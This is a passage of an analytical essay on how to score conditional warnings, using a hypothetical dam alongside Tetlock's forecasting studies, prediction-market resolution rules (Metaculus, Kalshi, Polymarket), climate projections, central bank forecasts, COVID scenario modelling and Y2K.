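Tetlock had reported a similar pattern in papers published in 1998 and 1999. He asked experts to forecast events in world politics and questioned them again once the results were known. Experts who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years tended to say afterwards that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Those who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or harden were likely to believe that it would have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. The surer the experts had been,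 the more likely they were to defend their forecasts in such ways. Those who strongly defended a failed forecast tended to remain as confident as before, while those who didn't defend it changed their minds.

These experts were mostly arguing that the predicted event had nearly happened, not that a condition was never met. Other evidence from Tetlock suggests that people argue less about conditions than one might expect, provided the conditions are definite. He asked experts to judge historical "what ifs" that threatened their theories, such as whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations. The experts' least common defence was to deny that the "if" part could have happened. Their most common was to accept the whole scenario but say it would have made little difference in the long run. In the Edge class, Tetlock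 says that American liberals and conservatives agree that an assassin almost killed Ronald Reagan in 1981, but disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have outlasted the 1980s without him as president. He says their answers matched their ideology so closely that the question could have been used in a test of ideology.

An assassination attempt is a much more definite event than an adequate repair, and these experts were judging whether something could have happened, not whether it did. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the argument over "adequately" is really about how dangerous the dam is, and that people argue about the condition instead because the word is vague enough to allow it.

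The economist John Cochrane has questioned whether results like these apply to warnings. Hanson's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) reports his argument that nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock studied, but that hedgehogs do very well at conditional ones, such as how GDP would change given a big stimulus. He may be right, since someone with one good theory of concrete might be poor at predicting what dam operators will do but excellent at predicting what happens if they do it. But if the economy disappoints after a stimulus, the hedgehog can say it wasn't big enough, so anyone who wants to test Cochrane's claim will first have to settle how big a stimulus would have been enough.

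### Telling a sound objection from an excuse

Tetlock doesn't treat the defences as bias in themselves. Each is a logically respectable objection and will sometimes be correct. If a spillway did get adequate repairs, an engineer who warned that it would fail without them has learned nothing about the risk and should stay as confident as before. Keeping the same view after an apparent miss is therefore not by itself a sign of bad faith.

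One test is whether the person would accept the same objection from an opponent. Experts in Tetlock's study often called their own failed forecasts near misses, but Collins notes that almost none of them asked Tetlock to excuse other people's failed forecasts on that ground. An engineer who calls a 60% repair adequate when the dam holds should also call a 60% repair adequate when the next dam fails, even though this voids a warning that would otherwise have counted as a success.

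Memory is a poor guide to what people meant. LeCompte reports that experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate, with hedgehogs distorting more than foxes. The experts also held unwelcome evidence to higher standards than evidence that suited them. A warner and a critic who try to recall a year later what "adequately" was supposed to cover will probably each remember a definition that favours them, and each will trust an old inspection report only if it supports their side.

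It is better to have the engineer and the critic both judge the condition before the outcome is known. On the day the crew leaves, each reads the repair record, writes down whether the condition is met, and is bound by that answer. If the engineer writes "inadequate", the dam's survival counts against the 40%. If the engineer writes "adequate", the warning is void for that dam, and the engineer gets no credit if it later collapses. An engineer could avoid every test by always writing "adequate", but would have to withdraw the warning publicly each time. That would please the operators, and it would embarrass the engineer if a dam then failed.

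If nobody did this at the time, a scorer can at least check whether the disputed cases matter. Suppose the operators of 12 dams clearly filled the reservoir without making the repairs, and three of those dams failed. In another eight cases people dispute whether the repairs were made, and two of those dams failed. On the 12 clear cases the engineer leads the critic by a total of 0.21. Adding all eight disputed cases raises the lead to 0.35. Adding only the disputed dams that held puts the engineer 0.735 behind, while adding only those that failed raises the lead to 1.295. Counting all the disputed cases or none of them doesn't depend on the outcome, and the engineer leads either way, which is some reason to accept the result. The two extremes show how much a partisan resolver could change it.

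Tetlock made a similar check on the forecasters in his book. Hedgehogs and foxes disputed about equally often whether events had refuted their forecasts, so allowing for the disputes did not help the hedgehogs catch up. Partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, because hedgehogs had more misses, but closed it only when the credit was implausibly generous.

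## Who rules on whether the condition was met

Someone has to rule in a blind resolution, and the four common arrangements would each treat a half-repaired spillway differently. The staff of a forecasting platform can apply written criteria, an exchange can apply its own contract terms, the holders of a digital token can vote, or the parties can appoint a panel.

### Platform staff

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. Metaculus likens the resolution criteria to a legal contract, and if the background notes conflict with the criteria, administrators follow the criteria. A forecaster who disagrees can tag the administrators in a comment for free, though Metaculus asks people not to do this more than once a week per question. If nobody complained about unclear criteria while the question was open, a complaint made after it closes needs stronger evidence. That seems right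 for the dam, because a critic who raised no objection to the word "adequately" for eleven months has a weak case for calling it vague the morning after a collapse. Metaculus may reverse a ruling that it later finds was wrong given the information available at the time.

If two people read the criteria carefully and reasonably interpret them differently, Metaculus would rather void the question than give one of them a bad score. It also tries to screen out such questions before they open. Its question-writing guidelines exclude any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. They also forbid authors to give themselves or other members the power to resolve a question, so an engineer couldn't post the warning and then rule on the repairs. Because nobody can judge a spillway in 15 minutes, the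 engineer would probably have to replace "adequately repaired" with something like "certified by the state inspectorate". An administrator could then rule by looking for a certificate, but the inspectorate would be making the difficult judgement, and forecasters would need to consider how good its inspections are.

### An exchange that interprets its own contracts

Kalshi is a US exchange for contracts on future events, regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Under its January rulebook (Kalshi, 2025), the value that decides a contract normally comes from an outside source, such as a government agency. Kalshi's own markets team makes the ruling. A trader can submit a "Request to Settle", but DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains that the request is only a suggestion.

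Traders can't force a formal review either, because Kalshi alone decides whether to start one before it pays out. If it does, a committee of its board, the Outcome Review Committee, has 24 hours to consider all the relevant evidence and decide. That is enough time to check a government statistic but not to find out how well a crew repaired a spillway. The committee's decision is final, and even the full board, which can overrule other committees, can't overrule this one.

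The January 2025 rules also cover results that nobody can determine. Kalshi may then pay each side according to the last traded price, so if a contract last traded at 10 cents, the buyer gets 10 cents and the seller 90. If there is no such price, or Kalshi thinks it unfair, the committee divides the money.

On 28 February 2026, Kalshi halted a contract on Iran that had attracted about $21.7 million in trading. The person whose fate it concerned had died, and Kalshi settled all positions at the last price before the death, citing an exception for deaths in the market's rules. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that on 2 March Kalshi filed an amendment to write the exception into its general rulebook. The amendment lets Kalshi settle at the last price before the death whenever a contract's main subject dies before the contract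 expires, and stop trading if it reasonably believes that the death has happened or is imminent.

The exception effectively made the contract conditional on the person staying alive. Traders who hadn't read the exception had bought a conditional contract without knowing it. An engineer who warns that a dam will fail "barring exceptional weather" has added a condition in the same way, and a critic may not notice it until such weather occurs.

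### A vote by token holders

Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It leaves most rulings to UMA, a separate system whose token holders vote on disputed answers. Polymarket describes the steps:

1. Anyone may propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond, and one who is right gets it back with a reward.
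2. For two hours, anyone may dispute the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. A dispute opens a new round of proposing. If somebody disputes the second proposal too, the question goes to a vote.
4. People post evidence and arguments on UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service, for 24 to 48 hours. Token holders then vote for about 48 hours.

An undisputed market resolves about two hours after the proposal, and a disputed one takes four to six days in total.

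The bond discourages frivolous disputes, but it also discourages people with small stakes from disputing. Ignoring any reward for a successful dispute, a trader with $100 at stake should post the $750 bond only if they are at least 88% sure of winning, while a trader with $10,000 at stake needs to be only about 7% sure.

Votes stay secret until voting ends so that voters can't copy each other. Voters who give the incorrect answer lose part of their stake, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). But the vote itself determines the correct answer, so in practice voters lose money for disagreeing with the other voters. A token holder who has read the inspection report and thinks the repairs were inadequate, but expects most people to vote "adequate", has a reason to vote "adequate" too.

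The same paper explains that, to protect against corruption, buying enough tokens to control the vote is meant to cost more than anyone could gain from it. But an existing large holder doesn't have to buy the tokens. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) points out that a small group could sway a ruling if voting power is concentrated or few people take part, and *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) cites evidence that large holders can influence rulings. In March 2025, Polymarket said that a large UMA holder had hijacked the ruling on one of its markets, and called the attack unprecedented.

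*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) cites news reports of that case and of another from July 2025, when Polymarket traders rebelled over whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. The traders could all see the same pictures of him but disagreed about what counts as a suit, which is the same kind of dispute as one over "adequately". A vote in such a case decides who gets paid, but it can't uncover a fact that everyone missed.

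A contract can fail to cover what happened even when the facts and the wording are both clear. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, where officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's system allowed only one outcome to be true. A contract that offers only "repaired" and "unrepaired" has the same problem if the crew stops halfway.

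### An appointed panel

Metaculus sometimes uses a *Resolution Council* for questions that it thinks could be among the top 1% in impact. The council is a person or group named in the question with the authority to resolve it. It chooses the answer that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus may replace a member who becomes unavailable. Forecasters know who will decide before they make a forecast, so anyone who distrusts the council can object early or stay out.

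A council suits a condition like "adequately repaired" better than the other arrangements do, because it can include people who understand spillways and can take longer than a day. It can also report how fully the condition was met. If the engineer and the critic have both given a probability for each of several levels of repair, the council only has to decide which level the crew reached.

Panels work less well if the parties appoint them late. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was quite unclear near the deadline how the bet should resolve, because the parties hadn't settled what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly. They ended up with an arbiter, who had to define the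 terms further as well as rule on them. An arbiter who defines terms that late can see who would win under each definition. Both bettors had agreed to the arbitration, which helps, but a warner and a critic who have quarrelled in public for a year may find it harder to agree on an arbiter. Appointing one takes almost no effort on the day the engineer issues the warning.

### What the resolver knows, and what the resolver gains

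None of these procedures requires the resolver to rule without knowing the outcome. Kalshi's committee considers all relevant evidence, and people can post whatever they like on Discord. The resolver can rule before the outcome, however, if the condition is a separate question that resolves first, as the parent question in a Metaculus conditional pair can. Allowing reversals then becomes a weakness, because people are more likely to ask for one after a collapse. One safeguard would be to allow reversals only on evidence from before the outcome.

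A single contract on "filled unrepaired and fails" doesn't separate the ruling on the repairs from the ruling on the failure. On Polymarket, a proposer who answers too early forfeits the bond, so people would usually wait to see whether the dam failed before ruling on the repairs.

The resolvers also have different interests. Kalshi collects fees from trading and settlement whichever side wins, but it also drafts the contracts and may not want to admit that one was badly written. Metaculus has the same conflict, and its competition rules give it sole discretion over every final ruling. Polymarket's published procedure doesn't stop token holders from voting on markets in which they hold a position. A panel's interests depend on who appoints its members. If the dam's operators choose and pay the experts, the engineer has good reason to worry that the panel will favor the operators.

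### What an unclear ruling pays

If the resolver rules that it is unclear whether the condition was met, a scored forecast is void, just as it is when the condition was not met. In a market, the effect depends on the contract. Suppose the engineer paid the critic 20 cents for a €1 ticket on failure, the ticket last traded at 30 cents, and the resolver then decides that nobody can tell whether the crew's repairs met the standard.

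| Rule for an unclear result | The engineer receives | The engineer gains and the critic loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, as in a called-off bet | 20 cents | Nothing |
| Last traded price, as Kalshi's rules allow | 30 cents | 10 cents |
| Half to each side | 50 cents | 30 cents |

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) lists four options for UMA's voters: yes, no, unknown (a 50–50 split) and too early.

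Traders who expect an unclear ruling will allow for it in the price. If p is the probability of failure given a clear ruling and u is the chance of an unclear one, a ticket that pays half in unclear cases is worth

(1 − u)p + u/2.

Suppose an unclear ruling pays 50 cents and has a 10% chance of happening. The critic, who thinks the dam is safe, puts the risk at 5%, but the contract is worth 9.5 cents to them, nearly double. The worried engineer's 40% becomes 41 cents, which is hardly a change. Prices of vague contracts on unlikely disasters will therefore overstate the risk.

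A refund leaves the fair price at p, and so does the last-price rule if the last price is fair. But under that rule, a trader who holds 10,000 tickets and expects an unclear ruling gains €100 for every cent they can add to the last price. Kalshi can reject an unfair last price, which partly solves this problem but gives its committee more discretion.

### Who gets scored

In a conditional pair, the ruling on the condition also determines which forecasts count. Suppose the engineer gives a 40% chance of failure if the operators fill the reservoir unrepaired and 1% otherwise, while the critic gives 5% and 1%. The crew does half the repairs, the operators fill the reservoir, and the dam fails. If the ruling is "unrepaired", the engineer leads by 0.36 to 0.9025, as before. If the ruling is "repaired", both score 0.98, so the engineer loses the lead. This is far worse for the engineer than a void,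 because their 1% forecast is scored.

The ruling can also change which forecasters are compared. Metaculus doesn't require people to answer every part of a question group. Suppose an inspector gave no forecast for the unrepaired dam but put the risk after repairs at 10%. The inspector is scored only if the dam is ruled "repaired", and then scores 0.81 and beats both of the others. Anyone who compares forecasters after a disputed ruling should therefore check who would have been scored under the other ruling.

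Unclear rulings also reduce the number of tests. If resolvers call a quarter of the met conditions unclear, the engineer and the critic need about 133 dams instead of 100 to get 20 tests.

### Changing the rules after people have bet

Resolvers sometimes have to clarify a rule while a question is open. Polymarket can publish "Additional context" for voters to consider, as long as it doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. Metaculus may also issue clarifications, usually when a question hasn't been open for long, because a late change could hurt people who forecast on a different reading. Kalshi's rulebook lets it replace a contract's source and alter the related terms after trading has begun. In its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025), Kalshi used emergency powers to amend election contracts it had already certified to the regulator.

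The regulator, the CFTC, has intervened at least once. On 12 July 2026, Kalshi notified it of an emergency rule that would force the liquidation of certain existing trades. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to fulfil open trades involving Michigan residents. Most of the CFTC's other activity that year was about event contracts more generally. The law firm Dechert, in *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026), reports that the commission asked for public comment on them on 12 March and that its staff issued guidance to exchanges the same day. Another law firm, Cahill (2026), describes a rule the CFTC proposed on 12 June on when it can block a contract.

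When an engineer explains in November what "adequately" meant in a January warning, no regulator oversees the explanation. A scorer can apply a simple version of Metaculus's practice and accept only clarifications the engineer made before anyone knew what would happen to the dam.

### Two contracts on what looks like the same event

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) examines how far prices differ when the same condition is worded in two ways. Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten prediction markets, covering 2018 to August 2025. They used language models to find contracts on different platforms that would pay out in the same circumstances, and had people check samples of the matches. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or closely related contract on another platform.

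A trader who buys "yes" on one platform and "no" on the other should pay about $1 in total, because exactly one of the two contracts will pay out $1. Gebele and Matthes found that, even after allowing for trading costs, prices were typically 2% to 4% off that total, including in the most active markets. They attribute the gap more to practical obstacles than to differences of opinion, since a trader exploiting it must tie up money on both platforms until the contracts resolve.

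Their main figures are for contracts that they judged to be logically related, so the gaps don't measure how much a change of wording matters. Wording could matter when Kalshi and Polymarket both listed contracts on the day's highest temperature in New York, because Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so someone who bought "yes" on one contract and "no" on the other, thinking the profit was certain, could have lost both bets.

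Two contracts can end with the same result without being the same bet. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) points out that contracts can give the same result for what happened and still differ over cases that didn't occur, because they use different thresholds, deadlines or rules for correcting a source. The engineer's "before adequate repairs" and the critic's "before any repairs" are equivalent if the crew never turns up, and differ only if the crew makes some repairs but not adequate ones.

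A gap of 2% to 4% is small compared with the 35-point gap between the engineer and the critic. But many warnings are about catastrophes with a probability of 1% or 2%, where an error of that size could be larger than the estimate.

### Conditions that nobody will agree to rule on

Disputes are rare on Polymarket. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counts 1,634 disputed markets out of 529,408, or 0.31%. The rate varies with how a contract gets its answer: 0.08% for those that use an automatic price feed, 0.15% for those that rely on a sports official, 0.66% for those with only a written description, and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source. Contracts with clauses about unusual cases had more disputes, which the paper attributes to contract writers adding such clauses when they expect trouble. Among these contracts, those that covered more of the possible cases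 had fewer disputes.

These rates would probably be too optimistic for warnings, because platforms don't list everything. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) studied 6,047 contracts about Africa and Latin America on Polymarket and Kalshi. He scored events from 0 to 4 on *settlement legibility*, based on whether they fit a repeatable template, have clear evidence to settle them and end at a knowable time. Sports averaged 3.99, elections 3.98, politics and governance 2.52, foreign policy 1.36, and security and conflict 0.67. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, had 292 contracts and about $54.4 million in trading. The civil war in Sudan had four direct contracts and about $41,000.

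The evidence that platforms list whatever is easy to settle is weaker than the contrast suggests. Adegbenro took 131 elections, referendums, coups, outbreaks of conflict and irregular changes of leader, and checked which had at least one contract. Events in the most legible third were 10.1 percentage points more likely to have one than events in the least legible third. That was half the margin he had set in advance, and he reports that the test failed. Nigeria's 2023 presidential election also fits the theory poorly. Elections are among the most legible events, but he found only three candidate contracts on this one, with about $4,600 in trading.

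Among the contracts that platforms listed, the less legible ones tended to attract more money. Adegbenro had predicted this, reasoning that a platform will accept a hard-to-settle contract only if many people want to trade it. Venezuela alone had 423 contracts with about $213.1 million in trading, and the largest were about possible US military action and whether Nicolás Maduro's government would survive. Adegbenro lists "invasion" and "control" among the terms whose application people dispute. So when a vague condition reaches a market, a lot of money may depend on the ruling.

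The dam scores badly on all three parts of legibility. There is no standard template for a damaged spillway, no official body that announces whether a repair was adequate, and no fixed date by which the operators must decide whether to fill the reservoir. It also lacks the worldwide attention that got the Venezuelan contracts listed. Most warnings of this kind will never have a professional resolver, so the warner and the critic will have to choose their own.

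## Testing the reasoning behind a warning whose condition never came about

If the operators repair the spillway before they fill the reservoir, even the best resolver can only rule that the engineer's warning is void. But the engineer may have based the 40% on a calculation of how the concrete behaves under load, or on what happened at other dams, and a scorer can check that reasoning against observations. This can give reasons to trust the engineer more or less, but it can't show what would have happened if the operators had filled the reservoir without the repair, which is what the counterfactual reading of the warning is about.

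A scorer who has the engineer's calculation can run it with the water level the reservoir actually reached. If the engineer has made many forecasts, the scorer can grade only those whose assumptions came close to what happened. If other operators have filled damaged reservoirs, the scorer can find out what happened to their dams.

### Running the model on what actually happened

In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published projections of global temperature for three emissions scenarios. Scenario A was a high extreme, B was a middle path they thought was perhaps the most plausible, and C assumed more drastic cuts than people generally imagined. Each projection was conditional on its emissions scenario, and actual emissions didn't follow any of the three.

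Scenario B overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%. But a projection can go wrong because the model responds too strongly to greenhouse gases or because it received the wrong quantity of them, and only the first is an error in the reasoning. To separate the two, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, use *forcing*, a measure in watts per square metre of how much greenhouse gases and other influences change the planet's energy balance. They calculate

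implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the answer is in degrees per doubling. They work this out once from the projection and once from observations, and compare the two figures. Because it needs only the published projection, nobody has to run the old model again.

Scenario B projected warming 54% faster than observed, but its forcing also rose 27% faster than the best estimate of the actual rise. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore only about 21% too high (1.54/1.27 − 1), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. The table shows all three scenarios with a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and below 0 for a projection worse than assuming no change.

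| Hansen scenario | Warming over time | Skill | Warming per unit of forcing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Too high | 0.38 | Consistent | 0.81 |
| B | Too high | 0.48 | Consistent | 0.79 |
| C | Too low | 0.66 | Too high | 0.28 |

Hausfather and colleagues did the same for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They counted a projection as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten were consistent on warming over time and 14 on warming per unit of forcing. Five projections became consistent after the correction, and one stopped being consistent. That one, published by J. M. Mitchell in 1970, fell in skill from 0.91 to 0.41. Like several early models, it ignored the time that oceans take to warm, which made its response too strong. It also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak. The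 correction can therefore also lower the score of a projection that was accurate only because its errors happened to cancel out.

The rise from 10 to 14 is less impressive than it looks, though, because the average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Part of the rise may come from uncertainty about the actual forcing, since a wider margin of error makes it harder to show that a projection was wrong.

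The method works poorly for Scenario C. Its forcing was roughly constant after 2000, but oceans respond slowly, so a model can keep warming after forcing stops rising. The formula then divides a rising temperature by a constant forcing, which makes the response look too strong. Hausfather and colleagues say the ratio is reliable only if forcing changes slowly and the response is close to linear. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, adds that different influences don't have the same effect per watt, and that the actual forcing is still uncertain, mainly because of aerosols (fine particles in the air). It says these problems make little difference for projections with nearly linear forcing, but that the correction works badly for C.

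### How much of the error to excuse

To make this correction, a scorer must also decide where the condition ends and the reasoning begins. McKitrick (2020), a critic of the paper, divides a projection into steps. Someone forecasts emissions, a submodel converts them into gas concentrations and then into forcing, and the climate model converts the forcing into warming. The emissions come from outside the climate model, so a modeller can fairly say that the forecast was conditional on them. But if the condition is "if emissions follow scenario B", the conversion of emissions into forcing is part of the forecast. Hausfather and colleagues start their comparison at the forcing, so they excuse errors in the conversion too. They report that the excess forcing in B came mostly from methane and halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). To decide how much of it to excuse, a scorer would have to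 find out whether people emitted less of these gases than Hansen assumed or whether the emissions had less effect on forcing than he calculated.

Critics also dispute which scenario to hold Hansen to. *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group, judges him by scenario A because he called it "Business As Usual". Whether the condition of A was met depends on whether one counts only carbon dioxide or all the gases. According to Hausfather and colleagues, the carbon dioxide concentrations in A and B were both close to what happened, but total forcing in A rose 97% faster than it did in reality. The choice of scenario matters less when the test is the implied response, meaning the warming relative to the forcing, because A and B both pass and A does slightly better.

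Testing the reasoning behind a warning is useful, but only within the range of conditions that people have observed. Suppose an engineer calculates that a dam wall bends 2 mm for every metre of water and will break at 60 mm, when the water is 30 metres deep. The operators stop filling the dam at 18 metres, and the wall has bent 37 mm, close to the calculated 36 mm. The engineer was right about the bending. But a critic who accepts the 2 mm figure and thinks the wall can bend 90 mm was right about it too, because they disagree only about the breaking point.

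The result depends on the model's structure still holding outside the observed range. Warnings of catastrophe are often about the point where that structure stops holding, so the model's success in the normal range supports them only weakly. A failure there would be more informative. If the wall had bent only 10 mm at 18 metres, it would reach the same 60 mm breaking point at a depth of 108 metres according to the model, and the engineer would need another reason to worry about 30 metres.

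### Forecasts on an interest rate that nobody expected

Central banks face a version of this problem several times a year. The staff of the US Federal Reserve write a forecast called the Greenbook, and the Bank of England publishes one in its inflation report. Both assume a path for the bank's interest rate, often a constant one, that may differ from what the bank expects. The forecasts are conditional on that path, which rates usually don't follow, but people had mostly evaluated them as though they were ordinary forecasts.

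Suppose a bank forecasts inflation of 3% assuming an interest rate of 4%, but expects to raise the rate to 5%. If each extra point lowers inflation by half a point, the bank really expects inflation of 2.5%. If inflation turns out to be 2.4%, a naive scorer records an error of 0.6 points, but 0.5 of that comes from the assumption.

The difficulty is that outsiders know neither what rate the bank expected nor how strongly it thinks that rates affect inflation. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, estimate the adjustment from the forecast errors themselves. They assume that

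conditional forecast − real expectation = Σ β × (assumed rate − expected rate),

where the sum runs over the quarters up to the forecast date and each β stands for the effect of a gap in one quarter. They then ask whether something the bank already knew when it made the forecast can predict the remaining error. If it can, the forecast is *inefficient*, meaning that the bank could have used its information better.

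The simpler version of the test assumes that the bank expects the same interest rates as financial markets, as measured by futures prices. Tests on 85 Greenbook forecasts from 1988 to 1999 and 22 Bank of England forecasts found evidence that both banks' forecasts were inefficient. Adjusting for the assumed rate could change the result in either direction. For US growth two quarters ahead, one version of the test without the adjustment gives a p-value of 0.23, meaning that an efficient forecaster would produce evidence at least this strong 23% of the time. The adjustment lowers the p-value to 0.04. For US inflation two quarters ahead, using a different set of variables, the adjustment raises it from below 0.01 to 0.75. A scorer who ignores the condition can therefore miss bad reasoning or find fault with good reasoning.

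Faust and Wright think the assumption about markets is too strong, so they offer a second version of the test without it. This version replaces the expected rates with the actual ones and uses a statistical technique to remove the resulting bias. Most of the evidence against the forecasts then disappears. Some remains against the Greenbook's growth forecasts for the current and next quarter, but none against the Bank of England's. This may be because the bank and the markets expected different rates, or because the test is too weak to detect much, which seems likely with only 22 forecasts. They warn that a bank could forecast badly for a long time before anyone noticed. In the published version, Faust and Wright (2008) conclude that outsiders could detect this sooner if banks reported unconditional forecasts instead.

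Faust and Leeper, in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, likewise want banks to publish the interest rate they expect first, then their inflation and growth forecasts, and only then their conditional forecasts. The dam's engineer could similarly publish an expected date for the repairs and the expected seepage through the wall this winter. These forecasts wouldn't test the 40% directly, but they would give a scorer something to check every year.

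Critics can also fault a conditional forecast without waiting for events. Faust and Wright cite economists who noticed that the Bank of England's forecasts assumed an unchanged interest rate but tended to show inflation returning to its target within about two years. That would mean the Bank never expected to need a rate change to reach its target, although it was changing the rate often.

All of this depends on the departures from the expected path being small. Faust and Wright borrow the idea of "modest" interventions, changes small enough for the economy to respond in proportion. An interest rate one point away from expectations may qualify. A warning about hyperinflation would concern a much larger change, such as a government ordering its central bank to finance the whole budget by printing money, which does not qualify. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts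 from Vector Autoregressions*, say that little work had been done on evaluating even ordinary conditional forecasts.

### Scoring only the near cases

If the correction is doubtful for distant cases, a scorer can leave those cases out. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of research teams, made projections for several months ahead. Each of its 14 published rounds between February 2021 and November 2022 had four scenarios, each a set of stated assumptions. Most rounds combined two levels of one uncertainty with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths for each scenario, and the hub combined their projections into one *ensemble* projection.

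Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, looked for the weeks in which a scenario had been close enough to reality for a bad projection to be mainly the modellers' fault. They judged this in two steps:

1. They dropped every week after a variant that the round had not anticipated reached 50% of infections nationally. This removed 79 of 400 weeks. The Delta variant, for example, ended the test of the earlier rounds on 26 June 2021.
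2. In the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario with data on vaccination and with later estimates of how the variants behaved, and kept the closest. Where they had no data to choose between two scenarios, as with the effect of social distancing, they kept both and gave them equal weight.

Another 29 weeks had no data because the official counts stopped in March 2023, which left 292 weeks. Two scenarios qualified in 173 of those weeks, and overall about 31% of the scenario-weeks counted.

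Howerton and colleagues based the choice on the assumptions rather than on which projection had come closest to the number of cases, so it resembled a blind resolution. They knew how the pandemic had gone, but their rules left little room to use that knowledge.

| | Cases | Hospitalisations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of results inside the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same share for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
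| Score relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to a four-week forecast | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The intervals should have contained 95% of the results, so the ensemble was overconfident, though much less so than the individual models. The scores in the last two rows penalise wide intervals and results outside them, and a score below 1 means the ensemble did better than the forecast it was compared with. The ensemble did much better than a model that assumed cases would stay at their current level. It did worse than a separate group's four-week-ahead forecasts, which is unsurprising because those forecasts could use much newer data for most of each round.

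Howerton and colleagues point out that their selection may "tip the scales" in the hub's favor. The hub made four projections, and the scorer afterwards picked the one or two with the best assumptions, while the rival forecasters had only one attempt. A warner who says what will happen under each of four conditions has the same advantage over a critic who makes one plain forecast.

If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections. They did in 24 of 42 combinations of round and measure. In the other 18, a scenario further from reality did better, which suggests that the hub's projections were sometimes accurate for the wrong reasons.

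Projections sometimes failed even when their measured assumptions were close. In two rounds from mid-2021, the scenarios had the transmissibility of Delta about right, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave and were the worst of the whole period. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low, neither of which any scenario had listed as a condition. The ensemble also did worst when the numbers were rising, which is when a warning would have mattered most. It correctly identified 24% of those periods, compared with 44% of the periods when the numbers were falling.

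This method relies on the near cases resembling the far one. If projections were good with 75% of people vaccinated, we can infer something about 70% or 80%, but little about a variant that escapes the vaccine entirely. The exclusions make this problem worse for anyone interested in disasters, because weeks were dropped when an unexpected variant appeared, and such variants often caused new waves. Howerton and colleagues were right to drop those weeks, even though hospitals still had to treat patients during them, since no scenario had covered them.

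The method gives no score for a catastrophe with no near cases. A scorer can get more cases by loosening the definition of "close". For the dam, the scorer might count reservoirs that operators filled halfway after completing most of the repairs, but the engineer and the critic hardly disagree about those. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with observed values in place of the assumed ones. This would use more of the cases, but the scores would again depend on whether the model holds outside the range that people have seen.

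### Places where the condition did hold

A condition that never came about in one country may have come about in another. Many computer programs written in the twentieth century stored the year as two digits, and in the 1990s experts warned that computers would confuse 2000 with 1900 and fail unless their owners repaired them. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on the problem, according to the Slate article *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*. On 1 January 2000 there were only minor faults and, as Quiggin later wrote in his essay *Y2K*, "everyone claimed victory". The sceptics said there had never been much danger, and the people who had organised the repairs said the repairs had worked. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, maintained that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work after early 1998.

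The economist John Quiggin, who had been a Y2K sceptic, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that comparing countries settles the matter, because some did very little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored it. A British campaign group advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the United States and Australia planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries. None of these places had serious failures. Small businesses and schools that hadn't made repairs also had few problems, even in countries where large organisations had spent heavily.

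People who had managed repair programmes noticed this too. In a newspaper article that the Cult Education Institute reposted, a bank's representative on an international working group says that the question of how late starters did so well "is plaguing all of us". There are several possible answers:

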